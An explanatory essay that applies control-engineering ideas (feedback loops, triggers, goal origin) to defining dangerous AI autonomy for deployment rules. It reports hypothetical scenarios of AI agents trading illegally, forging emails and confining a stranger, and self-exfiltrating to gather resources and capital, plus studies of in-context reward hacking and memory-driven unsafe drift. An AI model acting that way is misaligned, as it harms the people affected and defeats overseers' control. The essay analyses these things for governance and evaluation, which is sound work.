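# Feedback loops, triggers and goal origin as tests of dangerous AI autonomy

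## What a deployment rule needs from a definition of autonomy

A machine's autonomy is roughly its ability to act without someone directing each step. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines autonomy for AI systems as the capacity to act "without external direction or control". Rules for deploying AI often require more of autonomous systems, such as closer monitoring or a stricter safety check before release.

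The people who apply the rule need a yes or a no. An official must decide whether a product in a licence application falls under the section on autonomous systems. A company wants to know whether its new refund assistant needs the long approval process or the short one. An outside evaluator has two weeks to decide which category a system belongs in. The word "autonomy" gives them little help. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the field has no standard way to measure how autonomous an agent is. The EU's AI Act refers only to "varying levels of autonomy", which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets as covering everything from agents that need a person's confirmation for each action to agents that need none.

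Control engineering, the discipline behind cruise control and autopilots, has an older and sharper vocabulary for machines that act by themselves.

### Controllers and loops

Engineers divide a room's heating system into a controller, which determines the action, and a process, which is the part of the world that the controller acts on. The thermostat is the controller, and the heater and the air in the room are the process. The thermostat measures the temperature and subtracts it from the target temperature, called the setpoint. If the setpoint is 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C, the difference, called the error, is 3 degrees, so the thermostat turns the heater on. When the error reaches zero, it turns the heater off. By then the heater has warmed the air, so the thermostat is measuring a temperature that its own earlier action changed.

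That circle makes the thermostat a closed-loop system, which acts on measurements that its own earlier actions have affected. An open-loop system follows a plan without using the results of its actions. A heater on a timer is open loop because it comes on at six and goes off at eight, whatever the room's temperature. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback* makes the same distinction, based on whether the controller uses a measurement of the output it is controlling to determine its next action.

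A thermostat and a timer respond differently to the unexpected. If someone leaves a window open, the thermostat keeps the heater on for longer, while the timer shuts it off at eight even if the room is cold. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to a textbook on feedback, counts this robustness to uncertainty as one of feedback's two key properties. It also lists drawbacks, including that a badly designed loop can become unstable and that sensor noise spreads into the behaviour of the whole system. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* describes a larger problem that the mathematician Norbert Wiener saw in the mid-twentieth century. In its account of his work, a thermostat returns to its setpoint unaided without causing concern, but more complex feedback machines can escape the control of even well-trained operators.

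### Agents, harnesses and runs

Current AI agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes text in and produces text. On its own, the model has no loop and no memory between calls, so it answers one prompt and stops, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. The model can write a request to use a tool, such as a command to delete a file, but other software, called the harness, has to carry it out. The harness calls the model repeatedly, executes its tool calls and returns the results. Engineers often define an agent as a model plus a harness, but usage varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the company that develops the Claude models, treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, while Hugging Face keeps "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model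 works from.

A run is everything an agent does between starting and stopping. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails a test. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a command to open a file, and the harness opens it and includes the contents in its next call to the model. The model then writes a change, and the harness saves it, runs the test and includes the error message in the following call. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. In control engineering terms, the model and harness together are the controller, the programmer's files are the process, and a passing test is the setpoint.

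### Three questions about any system

With this vocabulary an assessor can put three questions to a thermostat and to an AI agent alike:

- Loop: does the system act on measurements that its own earlier actions have affected?
- Trigger: what starts it acting, whether a person, a clock, an event in the world or a time it chose for itself?
- Goal origin: which person, program or model set the goal that the system is now pursuing?

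Together, the answers make up the system's control profile. Two of the questions already appear in definitions that computer scientists use. Franklin and Graesser's 1997 definition, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reprint, describes an autonomous agent as one that follows "its own agenda" and whose actions change what it later senses. The link from action back to sensing is a closed loop, and "its own agenda" is a claim about goal origin. Wooldridge's 1999 definition has agents acting to meet their "design objectives", which means the goal comes from the designer. The two definitions disagree about whose goal an autonomous agent pursues, and neither mentions what starts the agent.

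### Five tests of a workable definition

A definition may be good science and still be useless in a rule. Five tests separate the workable ones from the rest.

Under the evidence test, the person applying the rule must be able to get the facts that the definition depends on. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which screened 896 academic papers for definitions, calls for terms that non-specialists can administer. Many current descriptions of agents do not meet that standard. *Mind The Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of eleven regulatory and policy frameworks, criticizes official texts for crediting software with reasoning and deliberation. An official with access to the logs can see that an agent sent an email, but cannot tell from them whether it deliberated first. The agent's own account is not enough either. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking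 agent that reports a booking, when what counts is whether the database holds a reservation.

Under the agreement test, two assessors who look at the same system should reach the same verdict. Anthropic applies this standard to its test tasks, with two domain experts judging independently, and shows how a small gap in the wording can defeat it. If a task requires a script but doesn't say where to save it, and the automatic checker looks in only one folder, a competent agent that saves it elsewhere fails. Agents also behave differently from run to run. If a definition depended on whether a system asks permission before it deletes anything, and a system asked in three runs out of four, two assessors who each watched one separate run would disagree 37.5 percent of the time. Facts about construction, such as whether the harness returns results to the model, don't change between runs. This favours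 the loop and trigger questions, while goal origin may be less stable.

The repackaging test requires the verdict to stay the same when a company merely relabels a system or sells it in pieces. When regulators accused Clearview AI of violating privacy with a facial recognition system built from as many as three billion images, the company answered that its algorithm was a neutral tool, separate from its database of faces. Clearview carried on in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law, so the argument may have achieved little there. A rule on autonomy would invite the same kind of argument. A vendor could sell a bare model, which has no loop, and let customers download a short script that supplies one. The rule would have no natural place to draw a line between components because, as Modular's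 *agent harnesses* observes, the boundary between a harness, a framework and a finished product is not sharp.

Some changes to a system are real, though, and should change the verdict. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and surroundings. A customer who lets a chatbot write to a live database has built a different system, even if the product's name is the same.

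The danger test is that the systems a rule treats more strictly should generally be the ones that can do more harm. Model size is a poor guide. Osmond and Jego contrast a huge, advanced model that only generates text, to which they ascribe no agency, with a smaller and older one that runs in a loop and can write to a database. The text-only model can still be dangerous, because people can act on bad text. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat the power to affect the world as a separate dimension from autonomy, and compare a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. None of the three control questions directly covers that power, so a definition built from them could do well on evidence, agreement and repackaging and still fail the danger test.

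Finally, a definition should pass a coverage test by excluding thermostats and including capable agents. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) examined one hundred legal and policy definitions of AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that would count a dollar-store calculator or a sundial as AI. Another third of the jurisdictions had no definition. Osmond and Jego say that framework texts on agents include some systems they should exclude and exclude some they should include, and prefer to define agency by the feedback loop itself. But a rule whose only criterion was a closed loop would cover every heating system controlled by a thermostat.

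In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2023) concluded from a similar exercise that regulators should stop using the term "artificial intelligence" to set the scope of a rule. Weitzel doubts that one definition can serve every field and wants legislators to decide, case by case, whether to err towards covering too much or too little. Both conclusions favour a rule that names specific properties over one that relies on a single broad term.

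### Five systems to classify

Definitions are easier to judge on fixed cases. The five cases in the table range from trivial to capable, and small changes to their details can change a control profile.

| System | Controller | Process | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Temperature sensor and switch | Heater and room air | Holds a room at the temperature a resident has chosen |
| Landmine | Pressure fuze | Explosive charge and whoever is above it | Explodes once, when enough weight presses on it, perhaps years after the soldier who laid it has gone |
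| Driverless taxi | Driving software | The car and its path through traffic | Carries a passenger to an address the passenger has entered, with nobody at the wheel |
| Coding agent | Model and harness | A folder of program files | Starts when a programmer makes a request, works until the task is done, then stops |
| Mail agent | Model and harness | A mailbox and the people it writes to | Starts every fifteen minutes by the clock, reads new mail, answers what its owner's standing instructions allow, then stops |

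The thermostat and the landmine are included to expose bad definitions. Both are simple, but the thermostat is harmless and the landmine kills, so a definition that puts them in the same class for the same reasons has trouble separating dangerous systems from harmless ones. Most people would call the taxi autonomous without hesitation. The two agents could share a model and most of a harness, but a person starts every run of the coding agent, whereas the mail agent's runs keep starting while its owner is asleep. Its owner would probably describe it as always on, although the model does nothing between runs.

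### Is autonomy a red herring?

A sceptic may doubt that any of this is worth the effort. One argument for that view, from 2023, uses four imagined systems set in 2028.

In one scenario, a financial firm tells a model to trade with allocated funds. The model has access to the firm's internal data, and some of its most profitable strategies turn out to be illegal, such as trading ahead of the firm's own customers. The people who review the trades notice nothing. In another, a terrorist group or hostile state asks an agent to plan how to blackmail a government into freeing a prisoner, and to present the plan before acting. The agent decides it needs a trial run, so it hires a cab company, forges some emails and has a stranger locked in a rented room, telling the contractors it is for a surprise birthday party. The group then rejects the plan, shuts the machine down and erases the logs, and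 nobody knows the stranger is there.

The remaining two go further. In the first, a laboratory's testers ask a model to build an autonomous version of itself. It copies itself outside the laboratory, infers from its training text that an autonomous AI must be malevolent, and starts to hide and gather resources. In the second, a group of enthusiasts instructs a system to be self-aware and choose its own goals. It does so and ends up controlling almost all the capital on earth.

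According to this argument, all of these systems were following instructions. If following instructions rules out autonomy, then nothing is autonomous, and the concept is mostly a distraction in the debate over whether a given risk is "really" misuse by people. Autonomy comes in degrees, and a less autonomous system is not necessarily safer.

This is a strong argument against some rules. If a legislature exempted systems that merely carry out instructions, the exemption would cover all four. The remark about safety is also fair, since people set the kidnapping agent's goal and could switch it off, but doing so made things worse.

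The dispute over misuse, however, is about where to put the blame after a harm, whereas a deployment rule has to apply before one. Someone must decide whether the trading model may have unrestricted access to the market, and the answer is yes or no even if the property behind it varies continuously. Laws often draw such lines. Blood alcohol varies continuously, yet a driver is either over the limit or under it, and nobody supposes that something special happens at the exact figure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that without some distinctions, regulators will hold very different agents to identical standards, which burdens some needlessly and leaves others without enough oversight. They propose a scale with several levels, but this requires regulators to draw a line between each level and the next.

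The four systems also differ in ways that an official could check. The trading firm chose its model's goal, whereas the enthusiasts told their model to choose its own. A few months later, that model was pursuing aims that none of the enthusiasts had set or could have named.

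## Find the feedback loops

A language model can be open loop by itself and closed loop in a harness, so an assessor cannot tell whether a system is closed loop until they have decided which parts belong to it.

### Draw the boundary and follow the outputs

The method has four steps:

1. Draw a line around the parts that decide what to do. These are the controller.
2. List everything that crosses the line outwards, such as messages, tool calls, saved files and payments.
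3. Follow each output and check whether it changes anything that the controller later reads.
4. Check whether that reading changes what the controller does next.

The loop is closed only if the answers at steps 3 and 4 are both yes. The landmine is open loop because the answer at step 3 is no. Its fuze measures weight, but nothing the mine did put the weight there, and the mine takes no further action after it explodes. The driverless taxi is closed loop because its steering moves the car, and its sensors then measure the road from the new position. The coding agent is also closed loop because its edits change the test result it reads next.

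The feedback loop is harder to find in the mail agent because people answer its replies and it reads those answers in a later run. An assessor who watches a single run may not see any of the agent's output return as input. The system boundary therefore needs to specify a duration as well as a list of parts, and a sensible duration is the time the system will be in service.

### Five loops to look for

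Systems built on language models can contain at least five loops.

| Loop | What goes out | What comes back | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | The next word or part of a word | The text so far | The rest of the answer |
| Tool use within a run | A tool call | The tool's result | The next action in the run |
| Memory between runs | A saved note or record | The same note, in a later run | How later runs go |
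| Retraining | Answers, tasks or logs used as training data | A model with new weights | Everything the model does afterwards |
| Through a person | Advice, content or a message | What the person does or writes next | The next answer, or the next version of the model |

Every language model has the first loop. It writes one word or part of a word at a time, and reads everything it has written so far before it continues. That text doesn't measure anything outside the model, so this loop alone does not make a system closed loop in the sense used here. Adding a score changes what the loop can do. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) had models attempt a task repeatedly and showed them all their earlier answers with a numerical grade for each. The answers improved as the record grew, even when the same model did the grading.

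Tool use is the loop most people have in mind when they talk about agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe it as planning, acting, observing the outcome and repeating. They do not count a system without this loop as an AI agent at all. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the loop as equations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

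- s(t) = context(s(t−1), a(t−1), o(t−1)). The model's context at step t is built from the previous context, the last action and the result of that action.
- a(t) = π(s(t)). The model, π, reads the context and writes the next action.
- o(t) = env(a(t)). The files, website or database return a result.

Another equation scores each step, and the loop ends when the score is high enough or some other stopping condition is met. The loop changes only the context and leaves the model's weights, the numbers set during training, as they were. So a company can truthfully say that its model does not learn after release, even though the agent built on that model adjusts its behavior after every command.

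Memory extends the loop beyond a single run, because the agent saves a record of what worked and retrieves it for similar tasks. Retraining goes further by changing the model's weights. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes offline methods, which train on records of past interactions, from online methods, in which the agent keeps adapting as it interacts. The difference matters to an assessor because with offline methods a person could usually review the data before training.

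The loop through a person is the easiest to overlook. A programmer who asks a chatbot for code, runs it and pastes the error message back is doing a harness's work by hand. The system may also change the person. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examines a system that recommends content and might push users towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. As a safeguard, earlier researchers had proposed rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for real clicks. The paper points out that developers commonly build such a model from past click data. If they do, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model's predictions, which in turn change what the system recommends. The safeguard removes the direct path but leaves one through the training data.

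These loops are nested. Text generation happens within each step of tool use, tool use happens within each run, memory links the runs, and retraining replaces the model that all the other loops depend on. Each outer loop is slower than the ones inside it and changes something that stays fixed while they run. Removing one loop leaves the others in place, so a vendor that switches off its coding agent's memory may still train the next model on customers' sessions.

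Loops can also run between systems, as they did between trading programs in the 2010 flash crash. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which thousands of agents handle a company's IT problems. One agent mistakes a harmless login for a stolen password and records this in a shared store. Other agents read the entry and start locking accounts, and the staff receive thousands of separate alerts about one mistake. Monitoring shows each agent working normally. An assessor who examined only a single agent would miss this loop.

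### A proposal to restrict closed loops

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* (Gordon Seidoh Worley, 2024), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes a rule restricting AI that can modify its behaviour without a training process that has a human in the loop. Worley argues that an open-loop system, which gets no feedback on how well its actions worked, cannot improve itself. Someone else has to improve it, and that gives a person the chance to ask whether the improvement is a good idea. Worley compares a nuclear "dead hand" device, which launches without a human decision, with a system in which a person must give the final order. The rule would probably be a moratorium, especially on AI used to improve itself or to train other AI.

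Worley concedes five problems, and most of them are failures of the tests that a workable definition has to pass:

- No system is truly open loop, because the physical world always carries some effect of an output back to the input. Engineers can build systems that ignore weak signals, but a rule would then need a threshold for "weak".
- Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop together, as a bare model and a downloaded script do, so the restriction fails the repackaging test.
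- A system can be open loop at one level of description and closed at another, like a language model whose weights never change but whose context does.
- A closed-loop system could pass for an open-loop one until it was too late to control it.
- People will go on improving open-loop systems, which can become dangerous that way too.

Worley would still include some limit on closed-loop AI and guesses, without any calculation, that a moratorium "perhaps makes us 20% safer".

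Jordan Reynolds raised two objections in the comments. The first is to the definition of a closed loop. Reynolds argues that output returning as input isn't enough, and that the input must also include an evaluation of how well the output served some objective. On this view, a chatbot that rereads its own text gets no such evaluation and is only "autoregressive", meaning that it predicts the next item from the previous ones.

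That is right about plain text generation, but the stricter definition would work poorly in a rule. A thermostat's sensor returns only a temperature, and the thermostat works out the error itself. If a rule covered only systems that receive a score from outside, a developer could avoid it by having the agent score its own results. It is safer to ask whether the system gets a measurement back, wherever the evaluation happens.

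The second objection is that industry already uses closed loops. According to Reynolds, most advanced process manufacturing uses some form of model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead with a model of the process, carries out the first step, measures again and replans. Many of these systems include neural networks, and they have been in use since the mid-1990s. The restriction would also cover driverless cars, ovens and advanced heating systems. Reynolds adds that engineers already limit how far, how fast and in which direction the controller in such a loop may move anything.

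Another commenter under *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* objected that the proposal makes AI safe only by severely limiting what it can do. Worley agreed and said that most AI safety policies do the same. When asked about models without memory, Worley also acknowledged that some systems are "more closed" than others, depending on how much feedback they receive and how much they use it. A regulator would therefore have to choose a threshold.

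Another problem with the proposal is that it treats acting on results and self-improvement as almost the same thing. A thermostat responds to the temperature changes it causes, but its rule for responding never changes. Few people want to restrict thermostats, so the worry must be mainly about systems that change how they respond. A rule based on closed loops does not distinguish those systems from thermostats.

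### Change the result and watch the next action

An assessor can test whether a feedback loop is closed by starting several copies of the system from the same point and letting each take an action. Half of the copies then receive the true result, and the other half receive a false result or none at all. If the two groups then behave differently, the returned result affects what the system does. The assessor also has to check that the system's action affected the result. Without that check, a landmine would seem to pass because it responds to a faked weight on its fuze, even though its own actions don't affect that weight.

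*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that withholds different amounts of feedback from agents. The agents had to write control software for simulated equipment such as tanks and heaters. In one condition, an agent submitted a program without the tools to check its own work. In another, it could build, run and test the program before its single submission. The other two conditions returned results from the hidden grader, one giving only a pass or fail and the other a detailed account of what went wrong. Seven models tried five tasks three times under each condition, for a total of 420 runs.

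Such a test also needs many runs to detect smaller effects. The benchmark ran each model fifteen times per condition. According to its paper, that many runs would reliably detect only differences in pass rate of roughly 45 to 50 percentage points when the lower rate is between 10 and 50 percent. A handful of runs can therefore show that a loop is closed, if behaviour changes dramatically, but cannot show that it is open. An agent may also ignore one false result and react to the next.

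In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered results instead. They gave models programming problems with a few example tests and swapped the correct answers of two tests, making both wrong. After each attempt, the model saw one test its program had failed and could revise the program, up to eight times. All six models did worse over the rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved steadily on the unaltered version of the same problems but kept getting worse on the altered one, so the false results clearly changed what the models did next.

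*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, requires a different experiment because its definition is causal. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that connects what a system observes to what it does. The paper's simplest example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three icy squares in a row. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. Trying to go right therefore gets it the cheese 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, going right works only 30 percent of the time, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn this goes left.

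A thermostat passes the closure test but fails this one. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps turning it on as the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent, but that a thermostat together with the process that created it is one, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built the thermostat differently. Similarly, they say that a system trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, is generally not an agent once its policy is frozen, but that the system together with its training process is.

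Whether a language-model agent adapts its policy depends on what the assessor counts as the system. Suppose a coding agent's "save" command starts deleting files. A capable agent would notice the missing files and stop using the command, even though its weights stay frozen. The policy has adapted if the system is the whole run, but not if it is a single call to the model. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a similar dependence in their own method, where the modeller's choice of variables affects which ones count as decisions. Their definition is closer to Worley's concern than closure is, but the assessor still has to decide what the system is before applying it.

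### Closure does not decide danger

The landmine and the thermostat show that whether a feedback loop is closed is a poor guide to harm. Closed loops can also differ enormously from each other.

Let x(k) be the number of degrees by which a room is too warm at step k. At each step a controller that can heat and cool measures the error and removes K times that amount, where K is called the gain. The next error is

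x(k+1) = x(k) − K x(k) = (1 − K) x(k).

With K = 1.2, the controller overcorrects by 20%, so each error is −0.2 times the one before. A room 3 degrees too warm becomes 0.6 degrees too cold, then 0.12 degrees too warm, and soon settles at the target temperature.

Now suppose the measurement arrives one step late, so that the controller acts on the previous reading:

x(k+1) = x(k) − K x(k−1).

The gain is still 1.2. The table assumes that the room had also been 3 degrees too warm one step before the start.

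| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error without delay | 3.0 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Error with delay | 3.0 | −0.6 | −4.2 | −3.5 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 3.9 | −3.0 | −7.7 |

After the first correction the room is slightly too cold, but the controller is still using the old reading of 3 degrees too warm, so it cools the room by another 3.6 degrees. Each correction comes too late and makes the next swing larger. Substituting x(k) = z^k gives z² − z + K = 0, and the size of the roots determines how fast the swings grow. For K = 1.2 both roots are complex numbers of size √1.2, or about 1.10. Swings grow when the size is above 1, and at 1.10 they double about every eight steps. The delayed loop settles only if K is between 0 and 1, while the same loop without the delay settles for any K between 0 and 2.

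Both controllers are closed loop, with the same gain, room and setpoint. A purchasing agent could easily make the delayed controller's mistake. If it reorders the whole shortfall every morning without counting the goods already on their way, it will fill the warehouse and then run out of stock.

Coding agents can make the same mistake in the software they write. In one task from the benchmark by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the agent must write a program that switches a heater on below 47 degrees and off above 52, in a chamber that responds slowly. The temperature must never pass 56 degrees. A program that follows the visible thresholds exactly can still fail because the chamber keeps warming after the heater goes off. The program therefore has to switch the heater off early while the temperature is rising.

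Telukunta and colleagues describe a related fault in agents themselves, by analogy with "windup" in ordinary controllers, where the controller keeps adding up the error after the equipment has reached its limit and later overreacts. They suggest that an agent's failed attempts can pile up in its context and set off a burst of retries, and they recommend trimming the failures out. They report no measurement of this, but an assessor can look in the logs for accumulated failures followed by a burst of retries.

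A rule that tests only for a closed loop therefore leaves out how strongly the system reacts, how old its information is and what it can damage. The limits Reynolds described on the speed and size of movements directly restrict how strongly the system reacts, and also cap the damage the loop can do before someone notices.

### How feedback changes a model's behaviour

Feedback can change the purpose of a language-model agent's work, as well as its size and timing. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. It usually develops in training, but it can also happen during use, when a model with fixed weights keeps revising its work in response to feedback. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. Chen and colleagues credit the idea to several 2024 papers, including *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* by Pan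 and colleagues.

In one example from their swapped tests, a model's first program was correct, passing every valid test and failing only the two wrong ones. After seeing one of those failures, the model changed the program to pass that test, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests. Crude cheating, such as writing the expected answer into the program, was fairly rare. For most models, 40 to 70 percent of the errors were "semantic drifting", the authors' term for solving a different problem from the one given. Often the model had decided that its first reading of the problem was mistaken. A reviewer would find this hard to spot, because the result looks like an honest attempt at a different task.

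GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, went wrong in different ways. GPT-5 tended to change its program to suit the latest result and change it back when a valid test appeared, so its score went up and down. Claude more often built further errors on the first one. After reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the number of hacking errors from a small open model, Qwen3 8B, rose from 229 to 855. When the researchers added examples with false test results to the training data, the number fell to 85. The model then did slightly worse on a separate set of harder problems, apparently because it had become more reluctant to accept feedback.

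Another approach is to have the model repair its own instructions. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models at first exploited loopholes in their written instructions 50 to 70 percent of the time. Having them criticize and rewrite those instructions typically reduced this vulnerability by more than 90 percent. But when a system edits its own instructions, it may be unclear who set its goal.

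Memory can produce the same effect more slowly. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a record of past cases with their ratings, and then a new request. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned high ratings before, against the interests of the user or the business. In one case, a medical assistant told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the memory, none of the models did anything unsafe. The researchers wrote the records themselves, though, so the experiment shows how memory changes an action, not whether agents would build up such records on their own.

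A second experiment closed the loop by having an agent keep its own memory over 100 simulated rounds of customer service. The researchers tested it with ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. With only ten requests per check, the exact round is not reliable, but the cause is visible in the logs. In the experiment with prepared records, telling agents to treat memories as references and not as rules reduced the average rate of unsafe actions from 71.8 to 51.4 percent.

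Retraining instead produced a gradual decline in safety. Shao and colleagues also studied models that set themselves programming tasks, solved them and trained on the results. All of these models became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful.

### Why fixed tests miss this

An open-loop test gives the system an input that the tester prepared in advance and checks the output. If a tester gives the two temperature controllers a reading of 3 degrees too warm, both output 3.6 degrees of cooling. They will agree on any other reading too, so they will get the same result on any list of readings and expected outputs. The difference appears only when a controller's output can change its next reading.

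The same applies to agents, which are harder to test because no tester can list all the situations an agent may create for itself. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) notes that a model can do well on fixed benchmarks and still fail as an agent, for instance by leaving out tool calls or drifting from its policy. The refund agent would have passed any check run before its first customer, and also a closed-loop trial that ended at round 50. A useful test therefore has to feed the consequences of the agent's actions back to it, include some false feedback, and run long enough for the slower loops to take effect.

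This is expensive, and much of it has to happen in simulation, which García-Carrasco and colleagues say cannot replace tests on real devices. Monitoring after release can fill part of the gap. But *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) says that most evaluation is still done only once, and its conclusions never reach the agent. The paper proposes evaluating live agents continuously and using the findings to improve them. Retraining is the only loop that tests before release cannot cover, because the retrained model does not exist yet. A rule can deal with it only by requiring a new assessment when the weights change.

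## Identify what starts each run

Two agents with the same feedback loops can have different triggers, as the coding agent and the mail agent do. Control engineers have studied triggers for decades, mostly because measuring and computing use limited resources. For example, a battery-powered sensor lasts longer if it measures less often.

### Clocks, events and alarms

A time-triggered controller acts at times fixed in advance. An event-triggered controller acts when a stated condition becomes true, such as when the temperature has moved half a degree since the last reading. Each time a self-triggered controller acts, it calculates when it will next need to act, and does nothing until then. Dental visits can be scheduled in all three ways: every six months, when a tooth hurts, or on a date the dentist chose after examining the tooth at the last visit. In a 2012 tutorial, Heemels, Johansson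 and Tabuada describe event triggering as reactive and self-triggering as proactive.

Most digital controllers use a clock because the mathematics is easier. Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, calculated how much performance this sacrifices. They compared two controllers that try to hold a randomly disturbed quantity at zero. One corrected the quantity at fixed intervals. The other acted only when the quantity had drifted a distance d from zero, and immediately reset it to zero. With disturbances of unit strength, that drift takes d² units of time on average, so they could choose d to make both controllers act equally often.

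If h is the average time between actions, the variance (the average squared distance from zero) was (3 + √3)h/6 for the clock-driven controller and h/6 for the event-triggered one. The clock-driven controller would therefore have to act 3 + √3, or about 4.7, times as often to achieve the same variance. Some of that advantage came from the sudden correction rather than the timing, but a clock-driven controller with the same sudden correction still had three times the variance of the event-triggered one.

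The drawback is that event-triggered systems are much harder to analyse, because the disturbances determine when the controller acts.

### A worked example

Take a process that follows x' = x + u, where x is the distance from the setpoint and u is the controller's push. Without a push, x grows faster the larger it gets, like the lean of a broom balanced on a palm. The controller measures x, sets u to −2 times that measurement, and holds u constant until it measures again. If the last measurement was x_k and s seconds have passed since then,

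x' = x − 2x_k, which gives x = x_k(2 − e^s).

At first x shrinks. It reaches zero after ln 2 (about 0.69) seconds, then changes sign because the controller is still acting on the old measurement.

With a clock that ticks every h seconds, each measurement is (2 − e^h) times the one before. The system is stable if that factor lies between −1 and 1, so h must be below ln 3, about 1.10 seconds. At h = 1.0 the factor is −0.72, so x overshoots but settles. At h = 1.2 the factor is −1.32, so each swing is about a third larger than the last.

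An event trigger needs a condition. One common kind compares the last measurement with the present value and fires when the gap between them, the error, is too large relative to x:

|x_k − x| ≥ 0.25|x|.

Substituting the formula for x gives e^s − 1 = 0.25(2 − e^s), so e^s = 1.2. The controller therefore measures again every ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18 seconds, when x has fallen to 0.8 of its previously measured value. The threshold of 0.25 leaves a safety margin, since x keeps shrinking as long as the error stays below half of x.

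A self-triggered controller would solve the same equation after each measurement and set an alarm for 0.18 seconds later.

In calm conditions, the event trigger here measures six times as often as a clock would need to for stability. It becomes useful when something unexpected happens. Each controller in the table starts at x = 1, and the clock measures every ln 1.2 seconds. In two of the rows, a disturbance raises x by 0.5 after a quarter of a second. Each cell gives the time of a measurement, with the value of x in brackets.

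| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shove, all three controllers | 0.00 s (1.00) | 0.18 s (0.80) | 0.36 s (0.64) | 0.55 s (0.51) | 0.73 s (0.41) |
| Shove, event-triggered | 0.00 s (1.00) | 0.18 s (0.80) | 0.25 s (1.24) | 0.43 s (1.00) | 0.61 s (0.80) |
| Shove, clock or self-triggered | 0.00 s (1.00) | 0.18 s (0.80) | 0.36 s (1.20) | 0.55 s (0.96) | 0.73 s (0.77) |

The event-triggered controller reacts to the shove at once, and the other two detect it at their next measurement. Without the shove, all three produce identical timing logs. The University of Notre Dame's *Event-Triggered Embedded Control* reports a simulated event-triggered system whose measurements also became periodic as it settled down.

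So an assessor who has only a log of start times may not be able to tell the trigger types apart. Deliberately disturbing the system exposes the event trigger, but it doesn't distinguish the clock from the self-triggered controller in this example, because the controller calculates the same gap for every x. To identify the type, the assessor has to look in the design for a schedule, a list of events the system responds to, or a line of code that sets the next alarm.

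### Why engineers prove a minimum gap

An event trigger can also fire too often. If the gap between events kept halving, from half a second to a quarter to an eighth and so on, the controller would have to act infinitely many times within one second. Engineers call this Zeno behaviour, after Zeno's paradoxes about endlessly divided distances.

To build an event-triggered system, engineers need a proof that the gap between events is never shorter than some fixed positive time, according to *Event-Triggered Communication and Control of Networked Systems for Multi-Agent Consensus* (2017). Ruling out infinitely many events in a finite time is not enough. For example, if the gaps are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a second and so on, their sum grows without limit, so any finite period contains only finitely many events, but the gaps eventually become too short for any real computer.

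The worked example has a minimum gap of 0.18 seconds between measurements, but the proof holds only without disturbances. Suppose a steady outside force carries x from just below zero to just above it. The trigger tolerates an error of a quarter of x, so the tolerance shrinks to zero as x does. Close to zero, each gap is about 0.8 times the one before, and the controller would need infinitely many measurements before x reached zero.

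The usual remedy is to build in a minimum time between events. In *periodic event-triggered control*, a clock determines when the controller checks its condition. *Asymptotic Behavior of Inter-Event Times in Planar Systems under Event-Triggered Control* (2022) notes that this method and self-triggering both exclude Zeno behaviour by design. In *Sporadic control of first order linear stochastic systems*, event-triggered controllers with a built-in minimum could still hold a process steadier than clock-triggered ones did.

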